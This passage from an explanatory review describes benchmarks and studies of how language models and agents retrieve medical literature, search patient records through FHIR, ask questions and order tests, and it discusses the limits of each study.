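GPT-4o gained less from the remedies, which raised its accuracy by up to 3.4 percentage points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. They didn't help on the other three sets, where it already scored at least 86% without retrieval. Both models are old, and newer ones may use retrieved passages better.

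Retrieval can't help if the model never starts a search. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the software searched for every question, but many newer systems let the model decide whether to search. In *Look It Up* (2025), models searched the web for 87.5% to 93.9% of general questions that needed up-to-date information. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), which tests the use of medical calculators, most models rarely searched, and one version of Qwen3 never did. A model trained in the same study to use tools averaged more than eight searches, so training can make models search more. Models are probably even less likely to search when nothing in the question suggests that information is missing or out of date.

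### Retrieval for rare cases

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of five openly available models, suggests that retrieval may help more with highly specialised questions than with common ones, which models can often answer from their training. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *When Cases Get Rare*. They wrote 639 questions based on case reports, articles in which doctors describe unusual patients. Each question gives the patient's history up to a point where standard guidelines no longer help, and asks what to do next.

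GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly by itself and up to 82% with retrieved case reports. The gain was far larger than in the study by Kim and colleagues, and the patients were more like B.

The test favours retrieval, however, because the 53,617 searchable reports include the one each question is based on. The team changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, but that report still contained the right answer. A real patient with an unusual combination of findings may have no published counterpart. The models also made many errors even when the team gave them the right report.

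The reference answers are less certain than those in an exam. A response counts as correct if it matches the care described in the report, but one patient's recovery doesn't prove that their treatment was the best choice. GPT-5.2 helped write the questions and graded the responses, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 grades.

### Searching a patient's record

A language model usually can't read a whole hospital record at once. In one dataset from Boston, the average patient's record contains about 3 million tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process. An agent has to search the record instead, usually through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that lets software exchange health data.

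*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 physician-written tasks using the records of 100 Stanford patients. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks. It did better at looking things up (85%) than at actions such as ordering a test (54%). The instructions made the searches easier because they could include the hospital's code for a test, such as "MG" for magnesium, and the answer to give if there was no recent result.

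Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, used 2,931 questions about individual patients in the Boston data. The table shows how o4-mini did when it could search once or several times, and with or without the ability to write and run program code:

| Agent | Share of the needed entries found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 58% | 22% |
| One search, with code | 58% | 33% |
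| Several searches | 71% | 20% |
| Several searches, with code | 68% | 50% |

With additional searches, the agent found more of the needed entries, but its answers improved only when it could also process the results with code. Three other models, using several searches and code, answered 44% to 47% of the questions correctly.

Some searches failed because the agent used the wrong code or looked in the wrong category. One question asked when a patient's breathing rate had first fallen below 23 that day. The agent searched for the international code for breathing rate, but the hospital used its own code, so the agent reported that no such measurement existed, although the record contained a rate of 21 at 2 a.m. In another case, the agent looked for measurements of a patient's ostomy output among the procedures and answered 0, when the record had 68 of them filed under observations. A doctor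 who received either answer would think the record had a gap.

The correct answer to about 24% of the questions is empty because the record contains nothing relevant. With only one search and no code, o4-mini answered 23% to 41% of these correctly, depending on the search tool. Even a correct empty answer can mislead, because the patient may have received the test or diagnosis at another hospital.

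*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 longer tasks based on real written consultations, in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist for advice and the specialist reads the record and replies. The agent has to do the specialist's work, including placing orders and writing notes. GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts.

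The scoring is strict because an agent must pass every check in a task, and tasks average 6.7 checks. If the checks were independent, a model that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of the tasks. A model with a 46% chance on every task would complete only 10% of them three times in a row. GPT-5.5 did better than that, so it must be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

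Errors in finding data caused only 12% of the failed checks across the 12 models, while errors in clinical reasoning caused 50%. The 12% may be too low, since an agent that misses a fact can also fail later checks that depend on it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, said a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that was in the record. GPT-5.5 made 42 tool calls per task, against 25 for Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its deeper search of the records helped. But Kimi-K2.6 also made 42 and completed only 17% of the tasks, so the number of calls alone doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead.

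Agents also need permission to read the information. MedAgentBench's nine functions covered laboratory tests, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, but not doctors' notes, so an agent could not have found a fact that appeared only in those notes. Baydili and colleagues argue that agents need limited permissions, records of what they do, and a way to hand problems to a human. Strict limits protect privacy and prevent harmful orders, but they can also keep an agent from seeing information that is essential to a patient's care.

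Each of the three benchmarks uses data from a single health system, in Stanford or Boston, so none tests whether an agent can get records from another hospital. They therefore don't show how many of the heart attacks and strokes missing from Kar and colleagues' data an agent could have found. That would depend on which hospitals share records, whether the agent is allowed to read them and whether it can match them to the right patient.

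### Asking questions and ordering tests

A record contains only what somebody has written down. A system has to ask the patient or order a test to get a new fact. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, tested how well systems do this on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The system can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. Every test has an estimated price, and a visit for questions and examination costs $300.

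MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one tries to limit costs and one checks for mistakes.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
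| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's main advantage over o3 alone was needing fewer expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitiser, then confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. But all five doctors on the panel are the same model, so they are likely to share gaps in knowledge that a human colleague might not have.

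The comparison with physicians is much less convincing. The 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the cases are online. The physicians' figure covers only the 56 most recent cases, although the models did no worse on these.

The experiment also made missing information easier to obtain than it is in a hospital. When a system requested a finding that wasn't in the published case, the gatekeeper originally replied that it was not available. This reply showed the system which requests weren't leading toward the diagnosis, so the team had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Every valid request therefore got an answer. In a hospital, a patient may not remember, a test may be too risky, or the result may arrive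 too late. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the study can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

### Searching before deciding to ask

Language models often answer even when they have detected that information is missing. In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this by having the model consult medical guidelines before it decides whether to answer or ask another question. They turned more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines into a network of about 22,000 medical terms and 100,000 links between them, such as one between a drug and a side effect.

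After each patient reply, KnowGuard searches this network for links related to the reply and to links it has already found. It ranks the new links by relevance, by how well they connect with earlier findings, and by whether they apply to that kind of patient. GPT-4 then receives the top-ranked links and the guideline text, and either gives a diagnosis or asks another question. In one example, the search connected a patient's abdominal pain with a type of HIV drug that can inflame the pancreas.

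The team tested the method on 3,061 simulated patients made from exam questions and other written cases. GPT-4 began with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The table shows unweighted averages over the three collections of cases:

| Method | Correct diagnoses | Rounds of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No separate decision about whether to answer | 54.5% | 8.5 |
| Model decides yes or no | 64.2% | 8.2 |
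| Model rates its confidence | 64.2% | 5.0 |
| Model receives full guideline documents | 58.4% | 2.8 |
| KnowGuard | 68.7% | 5.2 |

Giving the model full documents led to shorter conversations and less accurate diagnoses than asking it to rate its confidence. Dang and colleagues attribute this to information overload that led the model to answer too early. This is a serious risk for systems that search the literature, because extra medical knowledge can replace questions that only the patient can answer.

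In a second comparison, the methods also wrote out their reasons and combined several answers. KnowGuard was right 3.9 percentage points more often than the yes-or-no method and needed 7.3 fewer rounds, which is the paper's headline result. The team appears to have chosen KnowGuard's settings using the same cases, which would exaggerate the gain. Changing the weight of one ranking factor from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered accuracy on one collection from 73.2% to 68.5%, more than the headline gain. The simulated patients answered truthfully from a complete written case, so they never forgot a drug or misunderstood a question.

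### Gaps that a search can close

When B's second measurement is missing, a system faces the same limits as a doctor. The medical literature can't supply the measurement, and the system can get it from another hospital's record only if it has access and uses the right code. No search can find a measurement nobody took, a symptom nobody asked about, or a stroke nobody diagnosed.

A system can also fetch a fact and pass it to a fixed-input model. This helps the patient, but the pattern of missing data then differs from the one in the model's training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have atrial fibrillation and a 20% risk of stroke, while the other 900 have a 5% risk. Other hospitals made half of the diagnoses, so the home hospital's records show atrial fibrillation in only 50 patients. A model trained on those records and complete stroke data learns a risk of 20% for these 50 patients and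 5.8% for everyone else.

If an agent later finds the missing diagnoses for a similar group, the model correctly gives another 50 patients a risk of 20% instead of 5.8%. The 900 patients without the condition still get 5.8%, which is slightly too high, so the model predicts 72 strokes when 65 will occur. The better data are worth having, but the developer should recalibrate the model.

A system needs a reason to order a new test, and the training data may not provide one for B. Those data suggest that B's second value is close to 1.8, so with the weights (1, 1), there is a 95% chance that the predicted risk after the test would be between 95% and 99%. A system that orders only tests likely to change the decision would skip this one, even though B's actual result would lower the predicted risk to 50%. Something else has to prompt the test, such as a symptom that doesn't fit or a rule that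 every patient gets it.
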